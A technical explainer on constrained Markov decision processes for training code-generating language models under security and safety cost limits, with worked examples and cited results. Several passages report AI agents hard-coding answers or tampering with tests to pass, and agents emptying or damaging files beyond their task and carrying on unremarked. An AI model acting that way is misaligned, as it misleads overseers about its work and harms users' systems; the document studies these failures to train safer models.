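# Constrained Markov decision processes for safe reinforcement learning of code generation

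## How models learn to write code by reinforcement learning, and where safety comes in

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) mathematically describes a task in which a learner should maximize reward while keeping one or more average costs below stated limits. For a language model that writes code, the reward usually comes from running the program against tests. The costs can come from security scanners, program verifiers or a log of what the model did to the files around it. CMDPs extend ordinary reinforcement learning, which developers already use widely to train code models but which does not treat costs separately from reward.

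### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the system can be in), actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives a probability to each possible action in each state. The return of one attempt is the sum of its rewards, and the expected return is the average over all the attempts the policy might make.

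Text generation fits this description fairly well. In *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, the state is the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model itself, which already gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The transition rule simply appends the chosen token to the text. *Hista and Numca* (2026) states two further conventions. The reward is zero until the last step, and there is no discount, so the final reward counts in full however long the text is.

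Suppose a prompt asks for a function that looks up a user by name. The model writes perhaps eighty tokens, each counted as one step, and receives no reward until the program is complete. A test suite then runs, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it does not. A step can also be larger than a token. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each complete program as one step and lets the model try again after it has seen the test results.

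### From scores to weight updates

The usual training algorithms belong to the policy-gradient family. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their common loop: the model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights slightly in light of the scores. For code, a test suite can take the reward model's place. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $J$ for the expected return, the direction of the adjustment is

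$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The last factor is the change in weights that would make token $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected after that token. Training raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The formula does not require the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from any program that returns a number, such as a test suite or a security scanner.

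Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) became prominent in language-model work through InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). PPO usually estimates the advantage with a second network, the value model or critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. It also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding changes that take the ratio outside a narrow band. If the band is 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that token is 20% more likely than before. This limit lets developers take several update steps on the same batch, but it introduces some bias. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that the limit has no effect when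 the samples come from the same policy that the step updates.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the DeepSeekMath project, drops the value model. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 programs pass the tests, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Every token in a program gets that program's advantage. If all 16 pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, a weakness that Wang and colleagues set out to fix. If two of the four passing programs contain a security hole, they still get +1.73, so training reinforces them just as it does the two without one.

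Both algorithms are in current use, and tests supply much of the reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models, each trained in its own domain with GRPO, that DeepSeek then distilled into one model. Test cases or simple rule-based verifiers scored the tasks that were easy to check. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the competitive-programming stage uses only about 3,500 hard problems, but each training step runs 2,048 programs (16 attempts at each of 128 problems). Running them takes about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. NVIDIA made the reward strictly pass or fail to avoid reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the score without doing the task. A later stage trains the model as an agent that searches, edits and tests a software repository for up to 200 turns.

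The KwaiKAT Team chose PPO in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), partly because a value model allows training to penalise a single bad tool call without penalising the whole session. An agent receives the main part of the reward only if its patch passes both the tests that exposed the bug and the older tests that should keep passing. The same rule-based reward includes six penalties for behaviour such as garbled text and malformed tool calls. The team calls passing tests "necessary but not sufficient" for good training data, because agents in some successful sessions hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests. Yet none of the six penalties concerns vulnerabilities in the code.

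### Three kinds of checker

A checker is any tool that evaluates a program. Test suites, static analysers and formal verifiers check different properties, as a short Python function can show.

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Tests, on a database with one user called alice and none called zoe
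assert find_user(db, "alice") == [(1, "alice")]
assert find_user(db, "zoe") == []
```

The function passes both tests, but it pastes the caller's text straight into a command in SQL, the language of the database. In an attack called SQL injection, someone can enter `' OR '1'='1` as a name, which turns the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is true for every row, so the attacker receives the whole user table. Writing `WHERE name = ?` and passing the name separately fixes this, because the database then always treats the name as data.

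A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. It can catch the flaw above only if someone includes a hostile input. Security benchmarks include such inputs. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) uses executable tests for SQL injection, and warns that a program that passes them may still be vulnerable to attacks they do not cover.

A static analyser looks for known weaknesses in source code without running it. Here it would look for outside text that flows into a database command. That pattern is fairly easy to describe in a rule, but many weaknesses are harder. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison on code from GitHub Copilot, in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. Analysers also raise false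 alarms. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are slow when thousands of programs need a score at every training step, and that many of them require code that compiles, which a lone function often does not.

A formal verifier tries to prove that a program meets a written specification for all inputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The function searches an array for a value `x` and returns a position. Its specification has three clauses:

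- the position lies between 0 and the length of the array;
- if the position is less than the length, the element there equals `x`;
- no earlier element equals `x`.

Together they require the function to return the first match, or the length of the array if there is none. The program's author usually also has to add proof annotations, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, before the verifier can complete the proof. For `find_user`, a specification could require every returned row to have the requested name, and the injected text would violate it. But somebody would first have to describe the database's behaviour formally, which is far more work than writing two tests, and the proof would still cover only what the specification mentions.

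### Three meanings of "safe"

Security researchers usually take "safe" to mean that the finished program has no vulnerability. They commonly judge this against the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types that MITRE maintains. Wu and colleagues, for instance, count a program as secure if it contains no known exploit pattern from a defined set of CWE categories.

Models still fall well short of this. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks and ran every program against both ordinary tests and an attack. Among the newest flagship models in the study, released between February and July 2026, the share of programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the attack ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reward based on ordinary tests would not penalize these programs. The prompts did not ask for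 secure code. Every task involved a security-sensitive operation, so the figures overstate the rate for everyday programming.

"Safe" can also mean that the program is correct beyond its tests. A program can be unsafe in this sense without an attacker. For example, a sorting function that loses duplicate entries is wrong even if no list in the test suite contains duplicates. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites two sources of evidence that this happens in practice. EvalPlus exposed wrong programs by enlarging existing test suites, and PatchDiff documented incorrect patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repository issues.

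The two meanings overlap, and `find_user` fails under both, but other code can fail under only one. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) defines functional correctness by a program's intended inputs and outputs, and security by confidentiality, integrity and availability under attack. A function that encrypts messages with a weak cipher can return exactly the specified output and still be insecure.

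Agents can also do harm while they work. In one example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an agent was asked for a script that would append one file to another and still behave properly if run twice. The agent prevented double appending by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to touch. The merged file was correct and the task's test passed. Across the benchmark's 150 tasks, leading agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. These figures don't estimate how often agents do damage in normal use, because the researchers reworded tasks until an agent both succeeded and caused harm, then kept the best of those cases.

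User reports give another view of the same problem, though they are also a selected sample, since people report what went wrong. Of the reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

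The delivered program may look fine even when the agent has caused harm of this sort, so a checker needs the record of the agent's actions or the state of the machine afterwards. It also needs rules about what the task permits. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents that overstep their tasks, includes such rules for file operations. An agent told to delete a file may delete only that file, and may not create or modify any other.

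### What one reward has to decide

A designer who wants working, secure code can combine the test results and the vulnerability scan into a single reward. The simplest version is the share of tests passed, minus a weight $w$ if the program has a vulnerability. A program that passes all ten tests but allows SQL injection then scores $1 - w$, while a secure program that passes eight scores 0.8, so training favours the insecure program whenever $w$ is below 0.2. The designer has to guess how many passed tests are worth one vulnerability, because neither the test results nor the scan determines this.

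Making the weight $w$ very large doesn't solve the problem, because the model can then get more reward by writing nothing. Suppose the model's programs for a task pass every test but are vulnerable half the time. Their average reward is $1 - 0.5w$. An empty program passes no tests and has no vulnerability, so its reward is 0, which is higher than the average for real attempts once $w$ exceeds 2.

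Milder forms of this trade-off occur even without training. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a task where a program must handle a browser's list of preferred languages. One candidate worked but let an attacker insert extra header lines into the server's response. When the model was given security guidance with the task, its program blocked the attack but also rejected valid lists of languages, in four samples out of five.

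Published reward designs set by hand how much each objective counts. Wu and colleagues give 2 points for code that their vulnerability model classifies as secure and up to 1 point for staying close to the original program's length, partly because empty code would otherwise always count as safe. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts every check on the same scale and sums the results, which is also a choice of weights. When the sum included test execution, format, syntax and static checks, Qwen2.5-Coder's score rose from 0.297 to 0.308 on one coding benchmark and fell from 0.841 to 0.805 on another. Those scores measure only whether the code works, so they show that the checks can conflict even before security is added to the reward.

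The weight is also hard to set from what a designer is likely to know. An organisation may well be able to specify that at most one program in a hundred should contain a known vulnerability. It cannot derive $w$ from that requirement, because the rate that a given weight produces depends on the prompts and on the model's current abilities, which change during training. A CMDP takes vulnerabilities out of the reward and makes the one-in-a-hundred limit a separate constraint.

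## The constrained problem and what its limits promise

In a CMDP, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep every expected cost within its limit:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, k$$

where

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

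$J_R$ is the expected return, $J_{C_i}$ is the expected sum of the $i$-th cost over one attempt, and $d_i$ is the largest value the designer allows for that expected sum. A policy is feasible if it stays within all $k$ limits. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same notation, with a discount factor that makes later rewards and costs count for less.

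Suppose a program has a cost of 1 if a scanner finds a vulnerability in it and 0 if not. The average of this indicator cost is the share of programs the scanner flags, so the one-in-a-hundred requirement becomes $d = 0.01$. The average covers the prompts that arrive and the programs the model might write for each. A second cost, with its own limit, could count the files an agent changes without permission.

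Reinforcement-learning papers usually trace the framework to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The book considers a controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimises one while keeping the others within limits. Operations researchers had already worked on the problem. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, published a decade earlier, treats the case of one reward and $K$ cost limits.

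### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

The constrained problem looks awkward at first because averaging the token probabilities of two safe policies can produce an unsafe one. This happens because the chance of writing a particular program is a product of many token probabilities. Suppose a model writing the `find_user` function can introduce a vulnerability only by joining strings to build the query and then failing to escape the caller's text. One policy always joins strings but never forgets to escape. Another never joins strings, but would always forget to escape if it did. Neither ever writes a vulnerable program. A policy with probabilities halfway between theirs joins strings half the time and, when it does, forgets to escape half the time, so a quarter of its programs are vulnerable.

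The difficulty disappears if one describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This description is the policy's occupancy measure. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) defines it, for tasks of fixed length, as the expected number of visits to each state-action pair at each step. In text generation a given prefix can occur only once in an attempt. The occupancy $q(s,a)$ is therefore simply the probability that the model reaches prefix $s$ and then writes token $a$. The expected return and cost become weighted sums:

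$$J_R = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_C = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

The numbers $q(s,a)$ cannot be arbitrary. None may be negative, and the probability of leaving a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

$$\sum_{a} q(s',a) = \mu(s') + \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s,a)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states (the prompts) and $P$ is the transition rule. The equation holds for every state in which the model still has a token to write. The objective, the cost limits and these flow equations are all linear in $q$, so the problem is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem with well-understood solution methods. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the discounted version and a way to recover the policy from $q$. The policy's probability of taking action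 $a$ in state $s$ is $q(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $q(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$ available in that state.

Averaging two occupancy measures is equivalent to tossing a coin before the first token and following one of the two policies to the end. For the two string-building policies, this mixture never writes a vulnerable program. In general, mixing two policies this way averages their returns and costs with the same weights. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use this property in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to prove that optimising over multipliers can reach the same best value as the constrained problem.

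This linear programme is too large to solve directly for a language model. It has a variable for every prefix and next token, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{400}$ texts of eighty tokens. For an agent, the transition rule is also unknown, because it includes whatever the tools return. Developers therefore have to train on samples. But the linear form does show what a solution looks like. For long-run averages in a finite process, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* proves that a problem with $K$ cost limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $K$ states. With one limit, the policy may therefore need to randomise in one state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process never requires randomisation.

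### A mixture that no fixed weight selects

Suppose that a model can write programs in two styles, and that the figures below hold for every prompt.

| Style | Passes the tests | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| A: short and direct | 90% | 30% |
| B: careful with input | 70% | 5% |

The designer allows at most 10% of programs to be vulnerable. Style A alone exceeds this limit. Style B alone meets it and earns a reward of 0.70, but its vulnerability rate is 5%, only half of what the limit allows. If the model uses A for a share $x$ of its programs and B for the rest, its reward is $0.7 + 0.2x$ and its vulnerability rate is $0.05 + 0.25x$. The reward rises with $x$, and the limit requires $x \le 0.2$, so the best policy uses A for one program in five. It earns 0.74, or four more working programs per hundred than B alone.

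A single reward with a fixed weight $w$ on vulnerabilities gives style A an average score of $0.9 - 0.3w$ and style B an average score of $0.7 - 0.05w$. The two are equal at $w = 0.8$. The best policy always uses A below that weight and always uses B above it. At exactly 0.8, both styles and every mixture of them score 0.66. The one-in-five mixture is then optimal, but so is using A every time, which produces vulnerabilities at three times the permitted rate.

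Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues found the same pattern in a small monitoring task (*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). An agent moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored places, and as much time as possible in the third, unmonitored one. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each place solves the problem, but no fixed set of weights makes this the only optimal policy. If one of the monitored places has the highest weight, the agent stays there permanently. If both monitored places have low weights, the agent spends half its time in the unmonitored place, which leaves too little time for the other two. If the weights make all three places equally valuable, every policy scores the same.

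A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives the general reason. Any problem with a single reward has at least one optimal policy that never randomises. If the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, they can at best tie with a deterministic policy under any single reward.

Real training is usually less all-or-nothing than the two-style example, because prompts differ. On some prompts style A may pass many more tests for each extra vulnerability than on others. With a fixed weight, the model then learns to use A where the extra passed tests outweigh the penalty for vulnerabilities and B elsewhere, which can come close to the constrained optimum without choosing between styles at random. Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and this penalty can break the tie between A and B. If the starting model uses A and B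 equally often, and the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) with a strength of 0.1, a weight of about 1.35 produces the one-in-five mixture. The designer would still have to search for that weight, which primal-dual training does automatically.

The mixture also depends on how the model generates text after training. Some applications always take the most probable token. If an early token determines the style, a model trained to choose B four times out of five will use B every time, which is safe but earns only 0.70. If the limit were 25%, the best mixture would use A four times out of five. Always taking the most probable token would then produce A every time and raise the vulnerability rate to 30%, over the limit.

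### What an average limit allows

Suppose ten of 100 equally common tasks involve a database, and a model writes vulnerable code half the time on each of those ten and never on the others. On average, 5 programs in 100 are vulnerable, so the model exactly meets a 5% limit, but a user who asks only for database code gets a vulnerable program half the time.

Training can favour this arrangement. Suppose that on database tasks a quick style passes the tests 90% of the time and is vulnerable half the time, while a careful style passes 60% of the time and is never vulnerable. The other ninety tasks offer no such trade-off. Under a 5% average limit, the policy that earns the most reward uses the quick style for every database task, so all the vulnerabilities the limit allows fall on those tasks.

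*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect "safety compensation". The paper studies chat models and uses a learned cost that is negative for safe answers and positive for unsafe ones. Two answers with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, the starting model's average cost was already within the limit, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. An indicator cost avoids part of this problem because every secure program has a cost of 0 and so cannot offset a vulnerable one. A 5% limit therefore caps the overall share of vulnerable programs, but still allows all of them to fall on the same ten tasks.

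Designers can require more than a limit on average cost. The main alternatives are as follows, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the program and $c$ is an indicator cost.

| Limit on | Requirement | Database example, $d$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| the average | $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[c(x,y)] \le d$ | met, at 5% |
| each prompt | $\mathbb{E}_{y}[c(x,y)] \le d$ for every $x$ | broken, at 50% on ten prompts |
| the worst tenth of prompts | mean rate over those prompts $\le d$ | broken, at 50% |
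| every output | $c(x,y) = 0$ for every program the model can write | broken |

A per-prompt limit prevents low vulnerability rates on safe tasks from offsetting high rates on dangerous ones. In the example above, the model could use the quick style for only one database program in ten. Its pass rate on database tasks would fall from 90% to 63%, lowering the overall pass rate across all 100 tasks by 2.7 percentage points. In practice, the vulnerability rate for each prompt is hard to measure. If the model writes 16 programs for a prompt on which its true vulnerability rate is 10%, there is about a 19% chance that none is vulnerable. A training run with thousands of prompts would need far more samples than usual to tell which prompts exceed a 5% limit.

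Setting a limit for each group of tasks is a workable compromise, and it fits within an ordinary CMDP. The designer defines a cost that is 1 if the task involves a database and the program is vulnerable, and 0 otherwise. Since database tasks make up a tenth of all tasks, a limit of 0.005 on this cost keeps the vulnerability rate within the group to at most 5%. File uploads or password handling can have their own costs and limits. However, the designer has to identify the risky groups in advance, and each one adds a multiplier to training.

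Tail limits matter most when costs are graded by severity. Suppose that 18 of one model's 100 programs contain a flaw of severity 1. Another model has only five flawed programs out of 100, but four are of severity 2 and one is of severity 10. Both models have an average cost of 0.18, but the average over the worst five programs is 1 for the first and 3.6 for the second. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) calls this expected cost within the tail of the distribution the conditional value at risk. A limit on it would rule out the rare severe flaw. For single programs with an indicator cost, a tail limit is just a stricter limit on the overall rate of vulnerable programs. If 2% of programs are vulnerable, for example, the worst 5% have an average cost of 0.4.

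An agent's designer may care whether anything harmful happens at all during a session of many steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a limit on the probability of any harm during a session a joint chance constraint. They note that it is hard to enforce directly and that researchers often limit the expected number of violations instead. This substitute is safe because every harmful session contains at least one harmful action. If the average is at most 0.05 harmful actions per session, at most 5% of sessions can be harmful.

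Limiting the average number of harmful actions per session can be too strict, however. If one session in fifty contains five harmful actions and the rest contain none, only 2% of sessions are harmful, but the average is 0.1 and the policy breaks the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns robots, shows formally that an average limit on a suitable indicator cost is sufficient to bound the probability of any violation, but that the two requirements are not equivalent. With a discount factor, late violations count for less, so the average limit bounds that probability only approximately unless the designer tightens the limit to compensate.

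### Limits of zero and Slater's condition

If the cost is never negative, setting the limit on its average to $d = 0$ rules out every vulnerable program, however rare, so it is the same as a limit on every output. But it also violates an assumption on which much of the theory depends.

Slater's condition requires at least one policy that keeps every cost strictly below its limit. Paternain and colleagues assume it when they prove that the duality gap is zero. Bai and colleagues assume a somewhat stronger version, with a known margin, and use it to show that the multipliers stay bounded. The condition fails if the cost cannot be negative and the limit is zero, because no policy can then be strictly below the limit. A policy that never writes a vulnerable program is still feasible, but its cost equals the limit.

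The two-style example shows what goes wrong once it includes a third option, an empty program that passes no tests and has no vulnerabilities. At a limit of 10%, the best policy is still the mixture of A and B, with a corresponding weight of 0.8. At a limit of 4%, the best policy is to write B for 80% of tasks and nothing for the rest, which earns 0.56. At a limit of zero, the model has to write nothing for every task. Any weight of 14 or more makes this policy optimal, so the weights that solve the problem have no upper bound.

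A real model can write some code that both works and is secure, so a zero limit would not necessarily make it stop writing code. The limit would still cause a problem during training, because the multiplier rises when the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls only when the cost is below it. The cost can never be below zero, so each vulnerable program would raise the multiplier and nothing would lower it again. A language model also gives every token at least a tiny probability. Unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens, the model will always have some chance of writing a vulnerable program, so it cannot meet a zero limit.

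Peng and colleagues face a related difficulty when they replace the average limit with a limit on every answer. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, counts only the positive part of the cost, $\max(C, 0)$, so safe answers cannot cancel unsafe ones. This leaves no slack, because the new cost is never negative and its limit is zero. They call finding a model that satisfies the limit on every answer "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)", and instead claim improved safety on nearly all prompts. In their experiments, the method reduced the number of unsafe answers, while training under the average limit left it unchanged.

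Quint and colleagues treat a limit of zero as a different kind of problem and remove the forbidden actions from the agent's choices. A designer who wants to keep the CMDP can instead set a small positive limit, such as one program in a thousand. If vulnerabilities are the only constraint, this always leaves some slack, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Adding a second limit can remove that slack. If the designer also requires at least 80% of programs to pass their tests, every mixture of A and B that meets this requirement has a vulnerability rate of at least 17.5%, so the problem has no solution under a 10% limit on vulnerabilities.

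Bai and colleagues recommend training against a slightly tighter limit than the required one, so that small errors in the result do not break the required limit. A team that needs 1% might train for 0.5%. The "zero constraint violation" in their paper's title means that the final policy's average cost does not exceed the required limit. A policy can achieve that while a fixed share of its programs remains vulnerable.

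### From training to use

A training log may show an average vulnerability rate of 10% even though no single version of the model had that rate. In the monitoring task, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method for 400,000 rounds. As the multipliers rose and fell, the agent's behaviour switched between extremes, so it met its requirements on average over the run, but its policy at any one moment did not. In the two-style example, the model might use style A for a fifth of the training steps and style B for the rest. Developers release one saved version, and if they saved it during an A phase, 30% of its programs would be vulnerable.

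Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the multipliers after training and giving the policy their current values as an extra input. For a code model, this would mean scanning programs as users request them and using the results to adjust the multipliers. Averaging all the policies from the run would also work in theory, but it would require storing them all or finding one network that behaves like their average. Testing each candidate version separately before release is simpler, though perhaps none will meet the limit.

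The test needs enough samples. A model with a true vulnerability rate of 2% has about a 13% chance of producing 100 programs in a row without a vulnerability. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a team needs roughly 300 independent programs with no vulnerability among them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF, which trains chat models to be helpful under a limit on expected harmfulness, gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. The paper proposes a framework whose guarantees hold with a stated probability.

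Even an exact measurement holds only for the mix of prompts it was made on. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be best for every mix of starting states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this fails under a cost limit, because the best policy then depends on how often each starting state occurs. For a code model, the starting states are the prompts. If database tasks grow from 10% to 40% of requests, the share of vulnerable programs written by the model in the earlier example rises from 5% to 20% with the same weights.

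Attackers can shift the mix of prompts much further. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that Lagrangian training leaves chat models open to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, because it satisfies the limit only on average across training iterations. The paper proposes a fixed penalty as a rival method, which could bias the comparison, but the argument about averages does not depend on that method. An attacker who can choose the prompt will choose one on which the model does badly, which in the database example means a vulnerability rate of 50%.

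## Tokens, whole programs and repair turns as the steps of the process

A CMDP limits the costs added up over the steps of an attempt, so a designer has to decide what counts as a step. For a model that writes code, a step can be one token, one complete program, or one turn of writing, testing and repair.

| One step | State | Transition | End of the attempt | When the cost arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
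| a token | the prompt and the text so far | adds the token to the text | the end-of-text token or the length limit | at the last token |
| a program | the prompt | leads straight to the end | after the single step | at that step |
| a repair turn | the prompt, earlier programs and the checkers' feedback | runs the checkers and adds the new program and feedback | a program passes or the turns run out | at the last turn, or at every turn |

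Language-model researchers often start by treating each token as a step. In *From r to Q* (2024), the end-of-text token leads to a final state with no further rewards. *Back to Basics* (2024) points out that adding a token to the text involves no chance, so researchers can also treat the whole answer as one action. The task then becomes a decision problem with a single step, usually called a bandit problem.

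Without a discount, the constraint is the same in both versions. If the checker judges only the complete program, every cost before the last token is zero, and

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[c(x, y)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the finished program and $T$ is its length in tokens. A policy that meets a 1% limit in one version also meets it in the other. The choice mainly affects how precisely training can tell which tokens caused a cost.

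*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) includes every earlier program and test result in the state for each repair turn. The attempt ends when a program passes the public tests, whose results the model can see, or when the turns run out. Private tests then determine the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) uses a shorter state for repairing Dafny programs, containing the original problem, the latest failed program and the verifier's messages about it.

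The rule for ending an attempt can determine whether the model gets a chance to repair a security flaw. The `find_user` function with the SQL injection flaw passes its tests, so the rule used by Jain and colleagues would end the attempt on the first turn, before the model could repair the flaw. To allow a repair, the designer has to continue the attempt until the program also passes the security scan.

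The designer also has to choose which drafts count toward the cost. Suppose one model delivers a vulnerable program on its first turn. Another writes two vulnerable drafts, reads the scanner's reports and delivers a secure program on its third turn. If every draft counts, the first model has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 2, although only the second delivered secure code. If only the delivered program counts, the costs are 1 and 0. Counting every draft makes sense when a draft can do harm, for example because the tests run it against a live database.

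### Why a half-written program has no settled cost

The function below reads a file from a reports folder, whose full path is in `REPORTS`.

```python
def read_report(filename):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(REPORTS, filename))
    if not path.startswith(REPORTS + os.sep):
        raise ValueError("outside the reports folder")
    return open(path).read()
```

After the line that builds `path`, the function looks dangerous because a caller can pass `../../etc/passwd` as the file name, and `path` then points outside the folder. The next two lines make it safe by rejecting such paths. If the model had written the `return` line next instead, the same opening would have produced a vulnerable function.

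A prefix that looks safe can also become a vulnerable program. Suppose the model writes the check but ends with `return open(os.path.join(REPORTS, unquote(filename))).read()`, where `unquote` decodes the escape codes used in web addresses. A caller can write the two dots as `%2e%2e`. The check lets these through as ordinary characters, and the last line then turns them back into dots.

Many vulnerabilities are also omissions, so no line contains the mistake. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* that vulnerabilities rarely come from a single token and more often come from missing logic, weak checks or misused resources. Tan notes the same difficulty in formal verification, where it is hard to predict from partial code or a partial proof whether the verifier will accept the whole.

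Assigning a cost as soon as the text looks dangerous would therefore penalise some secure programs. In the example, it would discourage the model from joining paths even when the model later checks them.

### Assigning blame to tokens

Measuring the cost only when the program is finished gives the right value but little information about what caused it, which is the credit assignment problem. Under GRPO, if a 500-token program is vulnerable, all 500 tokens get the same advantage, including those in the function's name. Much of this cancels out because the same name also appears in secure programs, but it takes many samples to single out the few tokens that matter.

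A value model for the cost can be more precise. A prefix has no settled cost, but it does have an expected one, $V_C(s)$, which for an indicator cost is the probability that the finished program will be vulnerable. If $V_C$ of a finished program is simply its actual cost, then

$$c(x,y) - V_C(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t)\right]$$

Each token is assigned the change in expected cost that it causes. Suppose the model leaves out the path check 30% of the time, and that a program without the check is always vulnerable. The expected cost after the path line is then 0.30. If the next token is `return`, the expected cost rises to 1, so that token is assigned 0.70. If the model starts the check instead, the expected cost falls to nearly zero. An omission can therefore be traced to the token after which the model can no longer add the check. The changes add up to the program's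 actual cost minus the cost expected at the start, so assigning them to tokens does not change what the cost limit means.

The method depends on an accurate value model, and Tan's point about partial code suggests that such a model will be hard to train. Quan and colleagues' method, SRCode, avoids predicting anything from a prefix by having a much larger teacher model (Qwen3-Coder-480B) read each finished program. The teacher lists the tokens that implement a security measure, and each receives a bonus of 0.2. If it flags the program as vulnerable, a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws is spread evenly over all the program's tokens. PPO then trains on these bonuses and penalties plus the score from an ordinary reward model.

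This experiment tested what the token-level scheme adds, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The first column of results gives the share of C and C++ programs on the CWEval benchmark that were both working and secure. The second gives the share of programs on CodeLMSec in which CodeQL found no vulnerability.

| Training | Working and secure (CWEval) | No vulnerability found (CodeLMSec) |
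|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 28.9% | 75.9% |
| supervised fine-tuning only | 32.7% | 85.9% |
| fine-tuning, then ordinary PPO | 30.8% | 83.9% |
| fine-tuning, then PPO with token-level rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% |

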